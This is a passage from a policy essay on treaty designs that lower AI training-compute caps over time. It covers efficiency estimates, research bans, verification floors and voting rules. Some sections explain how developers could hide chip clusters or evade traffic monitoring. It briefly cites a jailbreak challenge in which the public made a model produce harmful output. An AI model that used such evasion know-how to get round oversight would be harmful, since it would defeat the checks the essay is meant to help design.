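Scholefield and colleagues also found that most proposals provide for revising their thresholds as algorithms improve. The suggested intervals range from a couple of months to a year. Some proposals add a second tier, in which only a joint international laboratory may train the largest models. A treaty blueprint by Tolga Bilge, for example, would reserve training runs above 10^23 FLOP for such a laboratory and ban all runs above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the combined rule included a shared laboratory, its drafters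 would have to decide whether the laboratory's limit should fall too.

### Restricting research instead of lowering the cap

Scher and colleagues accept that a constant cap loosens as training methods improve. Their remedy is to stop most of the improvement.

Scher and colleagues argue that lowering thresholds can't keep up with efficiency gains for long, because inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of chips. Their agreement requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. If efficiency tripled each year, that limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two and a fraction of one after three. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so after about four years inspectors would have to start monitoring ordinary PCs. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong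 even if it were.

Progress also comes in jumps, like the transformer's sevenfold gain, and a yearly schedule would be slow to offset them. Reviewers could vote for a faster cut, but only once they knew about the discovery, and they might get little warning. An entirely new approach to AI might need so little compute that no cap could contain it.

The agreement therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase capability or reduce the compute required. It also restricts research into training a model across scattered, unmonitored chips, and into better AI chips and how to make them. A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, decides which of this work may continue under monitoring and which is banned. Members may not fund, teach, publish or host banned research. Applied work, such as medical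 diagnosis, remains legal as long as it doesn't advance general capabilities. The draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further, covering any gain in the efficiency of frontier AI and all research into forms of AI other than machine learning.

A whitelist connects the research rules to the compute limits. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques that the technical body has approved, and inspectors check the code before a run starts. If nobody acts, the methods available for large legal runs stay as they are, the same kind of protective default that the combined rule gives the cap. Unlike a schedule, the whitelist doesn't require a forecast of how fast efficiency will improve. If inspectors find an unapproved technique in a developer's code, that is also evidence that someone has done restricted research.

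Some progress would fall outside the agreement's controls. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, so developers could use new training methods in them. Better ways of prompting an existing model don't count as training methods. To account for this, the agreement lets the technical body test models from approved runs, measure how much capability a given amount of compute now produces, and adjust the thresholds.

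Enforcement is the bigger difficulty. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading AI companies employed about 5,000 technical staff, and that about 70,000 people attended the top AI conferences. Authorities could interview some of these researchers, track where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer whistleblowers asylum. They would probably discover large secret projects, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware could pursue a new approach unnoticed.

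Counting researchers has also become less useful. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues could still reasonably write that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much by themselves. As of late 2026, AI does a growing share of the research at leading labs. A research ban would now have to cover what people do with models that are already legal, which Scher and colleagues warned would be more invasive to monitor than training.

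There are legal obstacles too. The main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricts information about nuclear weapons from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. Whether this is compatible with the constitutional right to free speech remains unsettled, because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have decided it. PauseAI, a campaign group, suggests the narrower measure of limiting the publication of training algorithms as training gets cheaper.

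Research restrictions and a falling cap would probably work better together than either would alone. The restrictions slow progress, including sudden jumps that a schedule can't account for, and the falling cap compensates for any progress that still occurs. In the version of their agreement published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make the agreement less effective. A scheduled decline would address part of that risk, but the rate of decline would have to reflect how well the restrictions were working.

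### How the limits would end

All these proposals leave some way to relax or end the limits. Miotti would let the future agency lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The agency would be judging its own abilities, and the draft doesn't define "compelling".

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, should have a years-long record of success, and experts should agree that its methods work for superintelligence. There should also be strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project. Governments might want solutions to unemployment or the concentration of power as well. Scher and colleagues think all this could take decades. But the conditions are not in the binding text, so the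 two governments would have to agree on them later, and either could refuse.

Finke examined how eight earlier sets of agreements end, including nuclear arms treaties, the Paris climate agreement and the ozone treaties. None was set to end once its members reached a stated goal. Most let countries withdraw, and several had a time limit.

A time limit is easy to verify, but Finke rates it low on accuracy because the date has nothing to do with whether AI has become safer. Developers who expected the agreement to lapse could also spend its last years preparing to expand. If the limits instead ended after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep them could cause an incident on purpose, and a good record under strict limits is weak evidence about what would happen without them.

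Finke considers progress in safety research and in society's preparedness the most accurate condition, though it is harder to verify. Finke describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues that illustrates this difficulty. Testers spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten test cases, and none succeeded in all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A review body that had raised a compute cap after the first result would have acted too early.

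Under Finke's five-year plan, the conditions that the new organisation proposes would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could agree on neither the conditions nor an extension, the cap would end, whereas under the combined rule a deadlock would lower it. Neither outcome depends on whether AI has become safer.

The combined rule could use conditions of this kind without the expiry date. A treaty might allow a vote to raise the cap only after independent testers found that developers had met certain requirements, but that would make raising it even harder. A more balanced version would normally require the usual ten votes out of 15 for an increase, but only eight once the testers had confirmed that the requirements were met. A minority could then block an increase until that confirmation came, but not afterwards.

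## How fast should the cap fall by default?

The examples so far divide the cap by three every year, on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Published estimates of the real pace range from about 1.3-fold to 60-fold a year. If drafters pick the wrong rate, the error compounds with every cut. The cap also can't fall indefinitely, because inspectors can't police very small training runs.

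### How a wrong rate compounds

Let *a* be the factor by which efficiency grows in a year, and *g* the factor by which the cap falls. After a year the cap is smaller by *g*, but each permitted operation accomplishes *a* times as much. After *t* years:

*permitted effective compute = starting cap × (a ÷ g)^t*

A cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls threefold a year reaches 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP after five years, however much developers have improved efficiency. Over those five years, the effective compute it permits rises about 410-fold if efficiency grows tenfold a year, but falls about 23-fold if efficiency grows only 1.6-fold a year.

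The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) says the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by early 2026, a hundred times the starting cap in this example. With tenfold efficiency gains, developers could legally match those runs in just under four years.

Even then, the cap would slow them down. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Without a cap, effective compute at the frontier would therefore multiply by 5*a* each year. With a cap that falls threefold a year, it would multiply by *a*/3. That is one-fifteenth of the uncapped rate, however fast efficiency improves, so a treaty that underestimates *a* would let some growth through but still reduce it.

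The formula compares the cap from one review to the next. The cap stays fixed between reviews, so if methods improve tenfold a year, the permitted effective compute rises tenfold before each yearly cut. More frequent cuts would make these rises smaller. Cutting the cap by 24% every quarter would produce the same threefold fall over a year.

### Where the estimates come from

Researchers have to estimate *a* indirectly. They collect models whose training compute they know or can guess, and work out how much less compute the newer ones needed for the same result.

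The threefold figure goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study by Ho, Besiroglu and others at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They compared how well 231 language models predicted text, and used statistical models to separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Their 95% interval ran from five to fourteen months, or from 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year. The two effects were hard to separate because compute budgets had grown while methods improved. The study covered only pre-training, and the researchers warned against applying the results to models trained on small budgets, which is where a falling cap would push developers.

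Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which innovations had produced the gain. They trained small models with and without each innovation and compared the compute needed to reach the same result. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate gains. The large exception was the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM, an older design, grew with scale. The advantage was about eightfold at a modest level of performance, 29-fold at a more demanding one, and around 350-fold when extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023.

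Gundlach and colleagues could account for total gains of about 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of these gains came from the transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. The benefits of both changes grow with compute.

This makes the historical averages a doubtful guide for a treaty. If developers switch to transformers and then only build bigger ones, their efficiency appears to rise every year compared with LSTMs, even though they have discovered nothing new. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the same series of models improves by 63% a year against LSTMs and not at all against ordinary transformers. The sensible baseline for a treaty is the best set of methods in use on the day it begins, and an average that goes back to 2012 may overstate progress from that baseline.

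The average pace may also hide sudden jumps, which would make a schedule set at that pace too strict in the years between them. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters and their results must be extrapolated a long way to reach 2023 compute budgets.

Building on this work, Byrnes (2026) estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that core training methods, apart from the transformer, have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes attributes most of the remaining improvement to better data, small models learning from large ones, and tuning for particular hardware.

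One of Byrnes's examples is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold saving in seven years. Byrnes's rough breakdown is sixfold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from using the hardware better, fivefold from learning methods and eightfold from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, together by 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. That is a better number for a cap than 30%, because a cap has to offset gains from data too. Byrnes admits to writing quickly and not being an expert in training language models.

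Other recent estimates are much higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 179 models' scores on 38 standard tests into a single capability scale and found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. This estimate depends on how much extra compute improves capability when the methods stay the same, which they worked out from only 12 models across three generations of Meta's Llama. Depending on the generation, the result ranged from no improvement to 50-fold.

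Ho (2026) reviewed the literature for Epoch AI and gave a best guess of tenfold a year, including both pre-training and post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Ho acknowledges that the data are weak, because developers often keep their training compute secret and tests become too easy before anyone can follow a trend for long. Ho's earlier work also assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that correcting this could reduce the growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

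*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The main estimate measures the compute needed to run a model at a fixed test score, so the combined figure is only a rough guide to training efficiency.

### Reaching a capability first, or copying it later

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which, unlike the other estimates, measures how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. For each of several capability levels, Scher measured how fast the lowest compute used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. A weighted average was 60-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold. Scher expects about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to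 200-fold. Some of the trend lines are based on very few models, and Ho points out that one of them implies a gain of 30,000-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Permitted effective compute after five years of threefold cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core training methods since 2018, without data | 1.3-fold | Falls 65-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Gains traced to known innovations, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | Falls 6-fold |
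| Tadepalli | Pooled estimate, mainly for running models | 2.5-fold | Falls 2.5-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Pre-training of language models | 2.8-fold | Falls by a quarter |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, measured by test scores | 6-fold | Rises 32-fold |
| Ho | All training, best guess | 10-fold | Rises 410-fold |
| MIRI | Copying existing capabilities | 16- to 60-fold | Rises at least 4,300-fold |

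The last row shouldn't be taken literally over five years. Copying is faster than discovery partly because developers can train a small model on the output of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Ho mentions DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. But Ho also explains that distillation doesn't give developers capabilities that no model has yet, so once they have caught up with the best existing model, they return to the slower rate of discovery.

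The relevant rate depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent. If no dangerous model exists yet, the cap has to stop anyone from building the first one, and the relevant estimates range from about twofold to tenfold a year. If some models from before the treaty are already dangerous, the cap also has to stop others from copying them. Suppose one of these models took 10^26 FLOP to train, and the compute needed to copy it falls 20-fold each year. If the cap fell threefold a year, developers could legally reproduce the model after about two and a half years. Cutting the cap 20-fold a year would prevent that at first, but would lower the cap to 10^22 FLOP in a year and a half.

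No schedule can keep up with distillation for long, so a treaty would do better to address it directly. Under the counting method in the online rules described earlier, a model distilled from a 10^26 FLOP model would exceed the cap however little compute its own training used. This rule would be hard to enforce because inspectors would have to trace where a model's training data came from. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them.

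### Would the cap itself change the pace?

All these estimates come from years in which training runs were growing quickly. A falling cap would make training runs shrink, which could slow progress. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if the most valuable innovations help only at large scale, limiting compute removes much of their benefit. It also makes such innovations harder to find, because they may do little in small experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, describes an extreme case in which better methods help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so capability stops growing soon after compute does.

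The same paper describes a possible effect in the opposite direction. A long-term limit might lead developers to make increasingly good use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. At present, a company that wants a better model can buy more chips. Under the cap, greater efficiency would be the main legal way to improve models, so money and talent would move into work on efficiency.

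Developers would still have plenty of compute for experiments, because the cap limits the size of each run and not the number of runs. A company with 10^26 FLOP a year could do a hundred runs at 10^24 FLOP or ten thousand at 10^22. It could no longer test ideas at large scale, but ideas that only work at large scale would be of little use to it anyway.

Tadepalli models whether AI's growing share of AI research could lead to self-sustaining acceleration, even if the number of chips and researchers stayed the same. In the model, this requires fast enough growth in both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it produces per unit of compute. Both grew fast enough in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, since it reflects deep uncertainty about the inputs. The pace of efficiency gains accounted for 45% of the uncertainty,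 more than all the other inputs together.

The model leaves out the compute used for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a cap on training would prevent such an acceleration. But it does show why a fixed schedule is risky. If efficiency grew threefold in the first year, sixfold in the second and twelvefold in the third, the total gain would be 216-fold. If the cap had fallen only 27-fold by then, the permitted effective compute would be eight times higher than at the start. Holding back efficiency gains is enough to rule out the acceleration in Tadepalli's model, which supports combining the cap with research restrictions.

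On balance, the evidence gives some reason to expect a cap to slow progress, at least from new designs that depend on scale. It bears less on gains from data, which Ho suspects explain much of the recent improvement. Drafters who chose a low rate because they expected the cap to slow research would be relying on an effect that nobody has measured.

### Gains that a training cap misses

Some methods make a model much more capable with very little training compute. Ho cites estimates that individual post-training techniques usually improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. On math and science tests, early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. A gain of that size offsets slightly more than two years of cutting the cap to a third each year.

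Counting post-training towards the cap doesn't solve this, since the techniques take so few operations. Reasoning models also do much of their extra computation when people use them, which a training cap doesn't count. Barnett warns that if longer running times could make a model dangerous, governments might have to monitor AI use as well as training. That would be easier if the dangerous uses needed large clusters, because inspectors would already be watching those.

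Reviewers could at least include such gains when they estimate efficiency. They would test each model with the best available post-training and generous time to reason, then compare its results with those of models from the start of the treaty, tested under the conditions usual at that time. The measured gain would be larger, so the cap would have to fall further to offset it. Reviewers would also have to retest older models, since a new way of using a model can improve one that finished training years ago.

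### The verification floor

The verification floor depends on what people can do with clusters that inspectors don't monitor. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, these clusters have up to 16 H100 chips. They assume the chips run 8-bit operations at half their rated speed, so 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second and reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. If the floor is 10^22 FLOP, a cap that starts at 10^24 and falls threefold a year reaches it in about 4.2 years.

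The starting cap is 100 times the floor, so lowering the cap can offset at most a hundredfold gain in efficiency. A faster schedule only reaches the floor sooner.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time until a cap that keeps pace reaches 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 9.8 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

After that, the cap is constant again. If Ho's best guess is right, a falling cap gains two years. A treaty could start with a higher cap to leave more room for it to fall. From 10^26 FLOP, a threefold decline would take more than eight years to reach the floor, but developers could legally train far more capable models in the meantime.

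The true floor may well be higher than 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen hidden chips need two years to break a cap of 10^24 FLOP. They would need eight months after the first threefold cut, 81 days after the second, 27 days after the third and nine days after the fourth. If inspectors typically take three months to find a hidden cluster, then after the second cut they would be too late to stop such a run.

Cheaters could also link several clusters. Ten groups of 16 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten weeks if the slow connections between them didn't slow training. They would, but developers are getting better at training across separate sites. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic, though he concedes that a skilled adversary might evade the traffic monitoring.

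Inspectors could lower the floor by monitoring smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues consider reducing the limit from 16 H100s to eight, which would double the time a hidden run takes. They are not very confident about enforcing even the current limit. They think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The limit of 16 was a compromise between what is dangerous and what inspectors can hope to find.

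### What happens if a state breaks out

A low cap limits what law-abiding developers can build, but it does much less to stop a government that decides to leave the treaty. The breakout time is how long such a government would need to build the forbidden AI, and so how long others would have to stop it.

The chips that run existing AI services can also train new models. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. The run would take the same time whether the legal cap was 10^24 or 10^22 FLOP, because lowering the cap doesn't remove any chips. Preparing the data and software would take longer than the run. A lower cap would lengthen breakout time mainly because developers who had spent years on small models might have trouble with a large one.

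Efficiency gains shorten the time a government needs to train a dangerous model. If training one takes 10^27 FLOP today and efficiency grows tenfold within a year, the government will by then need a tenth of the chips, or a tenth of the time with the same chips.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. But the world would lose the use of existing AI. Their draft instead keeps the chips, concentrates them in monitored facilities that others could disable, and lets the governing council limit how many new ones are made each year.

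A treaty could in principle tie the cap to breakout time. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used this measure, aiming to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Inspectors know how much uranium a bomb takes, but nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, so an estimate of breakout time for AI would mostly reflect its author's assumptions. Reviewers could still use it as a warning sign, because a growing stock of chips and better training methods both shorten breakout time, even if the exact figure is unknown.

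### Constant, indexed or steep

The simplest choice is a constant rate, such as a threefold cut each year. Developers know years ahead what they may train, and the rate doesn't depend on a measurement that someone could dispute. But the rate will almost certainly be wrong, and it will stay wrong until the review body acts.

An indexed rate would follow measured progress. One version sets each year's cut equal to the latest yearly gain in efficiency. If reviewers underestimate the gain in one year, the mistake stays in the cap for good. A better version goes back to the beginning each time:

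*cap = starting cap ÷ total efficiency gain since the treaty began*

If reviewers estimate the total gain at threefold after the first year when it was sixfold, they can correct this in the second year by using the right total, so past errors don't accumulate.

To measure the total, inspectors could keep a reference model trained with 10^24 FLOP when the treaty began. Each year they would find out how little compute the best approved methods need to match it on a broad set of tests. This would fix the baseline, and Gundlach and colleagues show that the choice of baseline can change the answer completely. The test would miss methods that developers keep secret, and developers would have a strong motive to hide them, since every gain they reveal lowers the cap.

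Measuring changes in pace is even harder. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress and found that their method could usually detect it within two or three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. They recommend using it only to flag cases that deserve a closer look. The method relies on a steady supply of new frontier models, which a cap would probably reduce.

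The remaining option is to set a deliberately steep rate, such as a tenfold cut each year, and have reviewers vote for a hold whenever progress proves slower. This suits drafters who fear underestimating progress more than overestimating it, and tenfold is also Ho's best guess. The next table compares the permitted effective compute, in FLOP, under tenfold and threefold cuts, assuming that no one votes for a change and that the cap stops falling at 10^22 FLOP.

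| Year | Threefold gains, threefold cuts | Threefold gains, tenfold cuts | Tenfold gains, threefold cuts | Tenfold gains, tenfold cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 10^24 | 3 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 2 | 10^24 | 9 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 3 | 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 4 | 10^24 | 8.1 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 10^27 | 10^27 |

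Both schedules reach the floor by year 5, so the steep one's advantage is limited to the first four years. Those years could be valuable if governments used them to improve inspections or restrict research, but a steep cap can't replace either. If efficiency only triples each year, the steep schedule also cuts the permitted effective compute to less than a tenth by year 2. Preventing that would take ten of the 15 votes, so the cuts could continue even if most members agreed that they had gone too far.

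A constant rate with a yearly correction looks like the most workable of these. The cap would fall threefold by default, and experts would then correct it by a finding of fact, as in the softer version of expert review described earlier, but based on the total gain since the treaty began. They could lower the cap below the schedule by simple majority, but would still need a supermajority for a correction that left it above the schedule.

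## Who pays when the reviewers cannot agree?

The 15 reviewers will often fail to find ten votes for any number above the scheduled cap, so the cap will fall on schedule and the members that wanted it higher will lose out. Under a constant cap, the members that wanted it lower would lose out instead, because a deadlock would leave the limit where it is. A government that dislikes the outcome of a deadlock may accept a compromise it would otherwise reject, so the schedule influences the cap even in years when the members agree.

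### How the fallback shapes an agreement

The classic analysis of this effect, *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), models local budget votes. An official who wants to spend as much as possible, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and residents can only vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending goes to a level that the law sets in advance, called the reversion point.

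Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $10 million and minds overspending as much as underspending. This voter will accept a budget of up to $12 million if a no vote would leave the schools with $8 million, and up to $16 million if it would leave them with only $4 million. A lower reversion point lets the official get a larger budget. If a no vote would leave $10 million or more, the official can't get any increase.

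Romer and Rosenthal suggested Oregon as a place to test this. School districts there needed voters' approval to spend more than an amount set by law, which depended on what the district had spent in 1916 and grew by 6% a year. Districts that had spent little in 1916 had very low reversion points, many of them zero. The model implies that these districts would later spend more than similar districts that had spent a lot in 1916. Romer and Rosenthal were still preparing the test when they published.

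They also warned the US Congress about a bill it was considering, which would review federal programmes from a budget of zero every five years. Its supporters wanted to get rid of wasteful programmes. But the threat of a zero budget helps the agency that runs a programme if the agency controls the proposals and most legislators would hate to see the programme end. A compute cap that falls by default poses a similar threat.

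The model covers a single vote with one proposer, in which everyone's preferences are known and nobody forms coalitions or trades favours. Treaty negotiations are rarely that simple, but the basic logic requires only that governments accept an offer when they prefer it to what would happen without a deal.

States that fear more capable models would have to offer something, such as money or carve-outs, to get a constant cap lowered, whereas under a falling cap the states that want larger training runs would have to make the offers. Among the states that want larger runs, a deadlock would hurt those that already have strong models less, because they could keep using them.

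### Fifteen members and two defaults

Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP when the 15 members meet. Six permissive members want to keep it there, four moderate members want 5 × 10^23, and five strict members want 10^23. Each member judges a cap by its ratio to the one they want, so a moderate member would rather have 10^24, twice their preferred cap, than 10^23, a fifth of it.

Suppose for now that any departure from the default requires ten votes. If the default is a constant cap of 10^24, a motion to cut it to 5 × 10^23 fails with nine votes, from the four moderate and five strict members. The permissive members keep the cap they wanted without conceding anything.

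If the cap instead falls threefold by default, a failed vote leaves it at 3.3 × 10^23. Nobody's preferred cap has changed, but the six permissive members now vote for 5 × 10^23 because it is higher than the default. The four moderate members also support it, and the motion passes with ten votes. The five strict members vote against it, although they would have voted for it under the constant default.

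The permissive members can't keep the cap at 10^24, though, because a motion to do so gets only their own six votes. The moderate members would rather have a cap of 3.3 × 10^23, a factor of 1.5 below their ideal, than one at twice their ideal.

The effect of the default depends on how many votes it takes to change it. In the next table, members can propose any cap they like. In the last row, two great powers can each veto any change, and one wants a cap of 10^24 while the other wants 10^23.

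| Votes needed | Result with a default of 10^24 | Result with a default of 3.3 × 10^23 | Result with a default of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten for any change | 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 |
| Eight to go below the default, ten to go above it | 5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 |
| Agreement of both great powers | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10^23 |

When a simple majority can tighten the cap, the default makes no difference in this example, because the nine members who want a cut have enough votes to pass it even if the default is to keep the cap constant.

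More generally, the one-way rule always produces a cap between the sixth- and eighth-strictest of the members' preferred figures, and the default can only move the result within that range. Here both figures are 5 × 10^23, so the default has no effect. In the earlier example, where nine members tried and failed to hold the cap, the sixth and eighth members preferred different figures, so the default determined the result.

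If every change needs ten votes, the range runs from the sixth figure to the tenth, or 5 × 10^23 to 10^24. If two powers each hold a veto, it runs from one's preferred cap to the other's. A default between those two caps completely determines the cap.

A falling default would therefore change most in an agreement like the one by Scher and colleagues, which gives the United States and China a veto each. In a council where eight of 15 members can tighten the cap, the default's main benefit is that nobody has to assemble a majority every year just to keep up with better training methods.

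A deadlock between two powers could last a long time. Suppose efficiency triples every year and both powers lower their preferred caps to match. A cap that also fell threefold a year would keep permitted effective compute level and stay between their preferred caps, so neither power would ever have a reason to give way. If the cap instead stayed at 10^24, after a year it would be three times what even the permissive power wanted, so that power would agree to some cut. But this assumes that it wants to limit effective compute. If it only wants the largest runs it can get, it will block every cut.

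### Who makes the offer

The table assumes that any member can propose a cap. In the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the council votes on changes proposed by the Director-General, whose position is similar to the school superintendent's.

Suppose the default cap is 3.3 × 10^23 and a permissive Director-General makes a single offer under the one-way rule. The moderate members prefer a cap of 5 × 10^23. They would accept anything up to 7.5 × 10^23, which is 1.5 times too high for them, because the default is too low by the same factor. The Director-General can propose slightly less than 7.5 × 10^23 and get ten votes. If the treaty instead cuts the cap tenfold by default, rejecting the offer leaves the moderate members with 10^23, a fifth of what they want, so they will even vote to keep the cap at 10^24.

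| Who controls the proposals | Default of 10^24 | Default of 3.3 × 10^23 | Default of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strict member | Just over 2.5 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| A moderate member | 5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 |
| A permissive member | 10^24 | Just under 7.5 × 10^23 | 10^24 |

If a permissive member controls the proposals, any scheduled cut of more than fourfold results in no cut. Romer and Rosenthal found the same result for school budgets, and it weakens the case for a deliberately steep schedule. Drafters might schedule tenfold cuts out of caution, but the moderate members would then vote for a hold every year because they consider a tenfold cut much worse. A constant cap has the opposite problem if a strict member controls the proposals. The moderate members would then accept just over 2.5 × 10^23 to avoid staying at 10^24, a lower cap than the threefold schedule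 would have produced.

When each decision becomes the next default, a proposer can usually exploit voters only once. Once residents approve an excessive school budget, it becomes the fallback, so they can safely reject any further increase. Ingberman (1985), in *Running against the status quo*, analysed how spending changes over time under this rule. A default that falls on schedule gives the proposer new leverage at every review. If the council agrees to 7.5 × 10^23 this year, next year's default is 2.5 × 10^23. Moderate members who still want 5 × 10^23 will then accept almost 10^24 to avoid that default.

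The remedy is to let every member make proposals. Moderate members could then hold out for 5 × 10^23, knowing that the permissive members would accept it rather than let the cap fall. The ballot described earlier, in which each member writes down a preferred cap, gives the same result under all three defaults in the table, without bargaining over the order of motions.

### When today's cut becomes tomorrow's default

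So far, members have considered only the coming year. But if the schedule continues from the level they choose, a vote also changes the default for every later review. Members who expect to disagree in the future may then reject a cut they would all like today.

Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, studied negotiations in which participants' preferences change over time and each agreement stays in force until the next. They found that participants disagree more often than they would if the default did not depend on their past decisions. Under some conditions, participants never agree on anything. This can happen even if they want almost the same things, provided they care enough about the future.

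Small differences between two governments can grow when both must agree to any change in the cap. Suppose the stricter one wants a low cap whenever it thinks the chance of a catastrophe is above 5%, and the more permissive one whenever the chance is above 6%. If both put the chance at 6.5%, both want a low cap this year. But the permissive government knows that if the estimate later drops to 5.5%, the stricter one will refuse to raise the cap again. So it withholds its consent until the estimate reaches, say, 8%. Low caps are now harder to get, so once the stricter government has one, it won't give it up until the estimate drops to perhaps 3%. That gives the permissive government a reason to wait even longer. The governments' original thresholds were one percentage point apart, but they now act as if the gap were five points.

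Ingberman's model assumes short-sighted voters, who would not have this problem because they would vote for whatever suited them this year. Diplomats negotiating over a technology they consider decisive for national power would probably look further ahead.

The one-way rule makes the problem worse for cuts than for holds. A permanent cut takes eight votes to pass and ten to undo, so a member unsure about a cut risks being stuck with it. A hold takes ten votes, but eight members can reverse it a year later by accelerating. Strict members can therefore agree to a hold fairly safely, while permissive members have good reason to refuse a cut. This partly offsets the rule's bias towards tightening.

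### Would expiry dates help?

If accelerations expired after a year unless members renewed them, agreeing to one would be less risky. Suppose seven members support a tenfold cut after a worrying discovery, and an eighth is undecided. The eighth thinks there is an even chance that the alarm is real, and inspectors will know within a year. It values the first year of the cut at 1 point, as a precaution. Each of the next five years is also worth 1 point if the alarm is real, but minus 2 points if it is false. Even if the alarm is false, six strict members will refuse to undo the cut.

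*value of a permanent cut = 1 + ½ × (5 × 1) − ½ × (5 × 2) = −1.5*

*value of an expiring cut = 1 + ½ × (5 × 1) = 3.5*

The member rejects the permanent cut but accepts the expiring one, which it can renew if the concern turns out to be justified. If the council could only make permanent cuts, it would make none, and the cap would fall no faster than scheduled in the year when members were most worried.

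These numbers assume that the other seven members stay loyal. Expiry makes a cut easier to pass but harder to keep, because in practice renewal creates a new deadlock every year, and this time it hurts the strict members. Any one of the eight could demand an exemption for its own laboratories in return for its vote, and if the members couldn't agree, the cap would go back up.

Holding the cap at its new level until the original schedule catches up would avoid the renewal votes. A mistaken tenfold cut would do most of its damage in the first year, after which the cap would be nearly back on schedule. Members who still wanted a lower cap could propose another cut.

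Neither version suits a lasting gain in efficiency, but the experts' yearly correction could deal with that. If they overestimated the gain, a simple majority could later return the cap to the schedule. The drafters could then make all other accelerations temporary. Members would still disagree about risk, but a vote about one year's danger would no longer change the cap for every later year.

### How the Iran snapback reversed the veto

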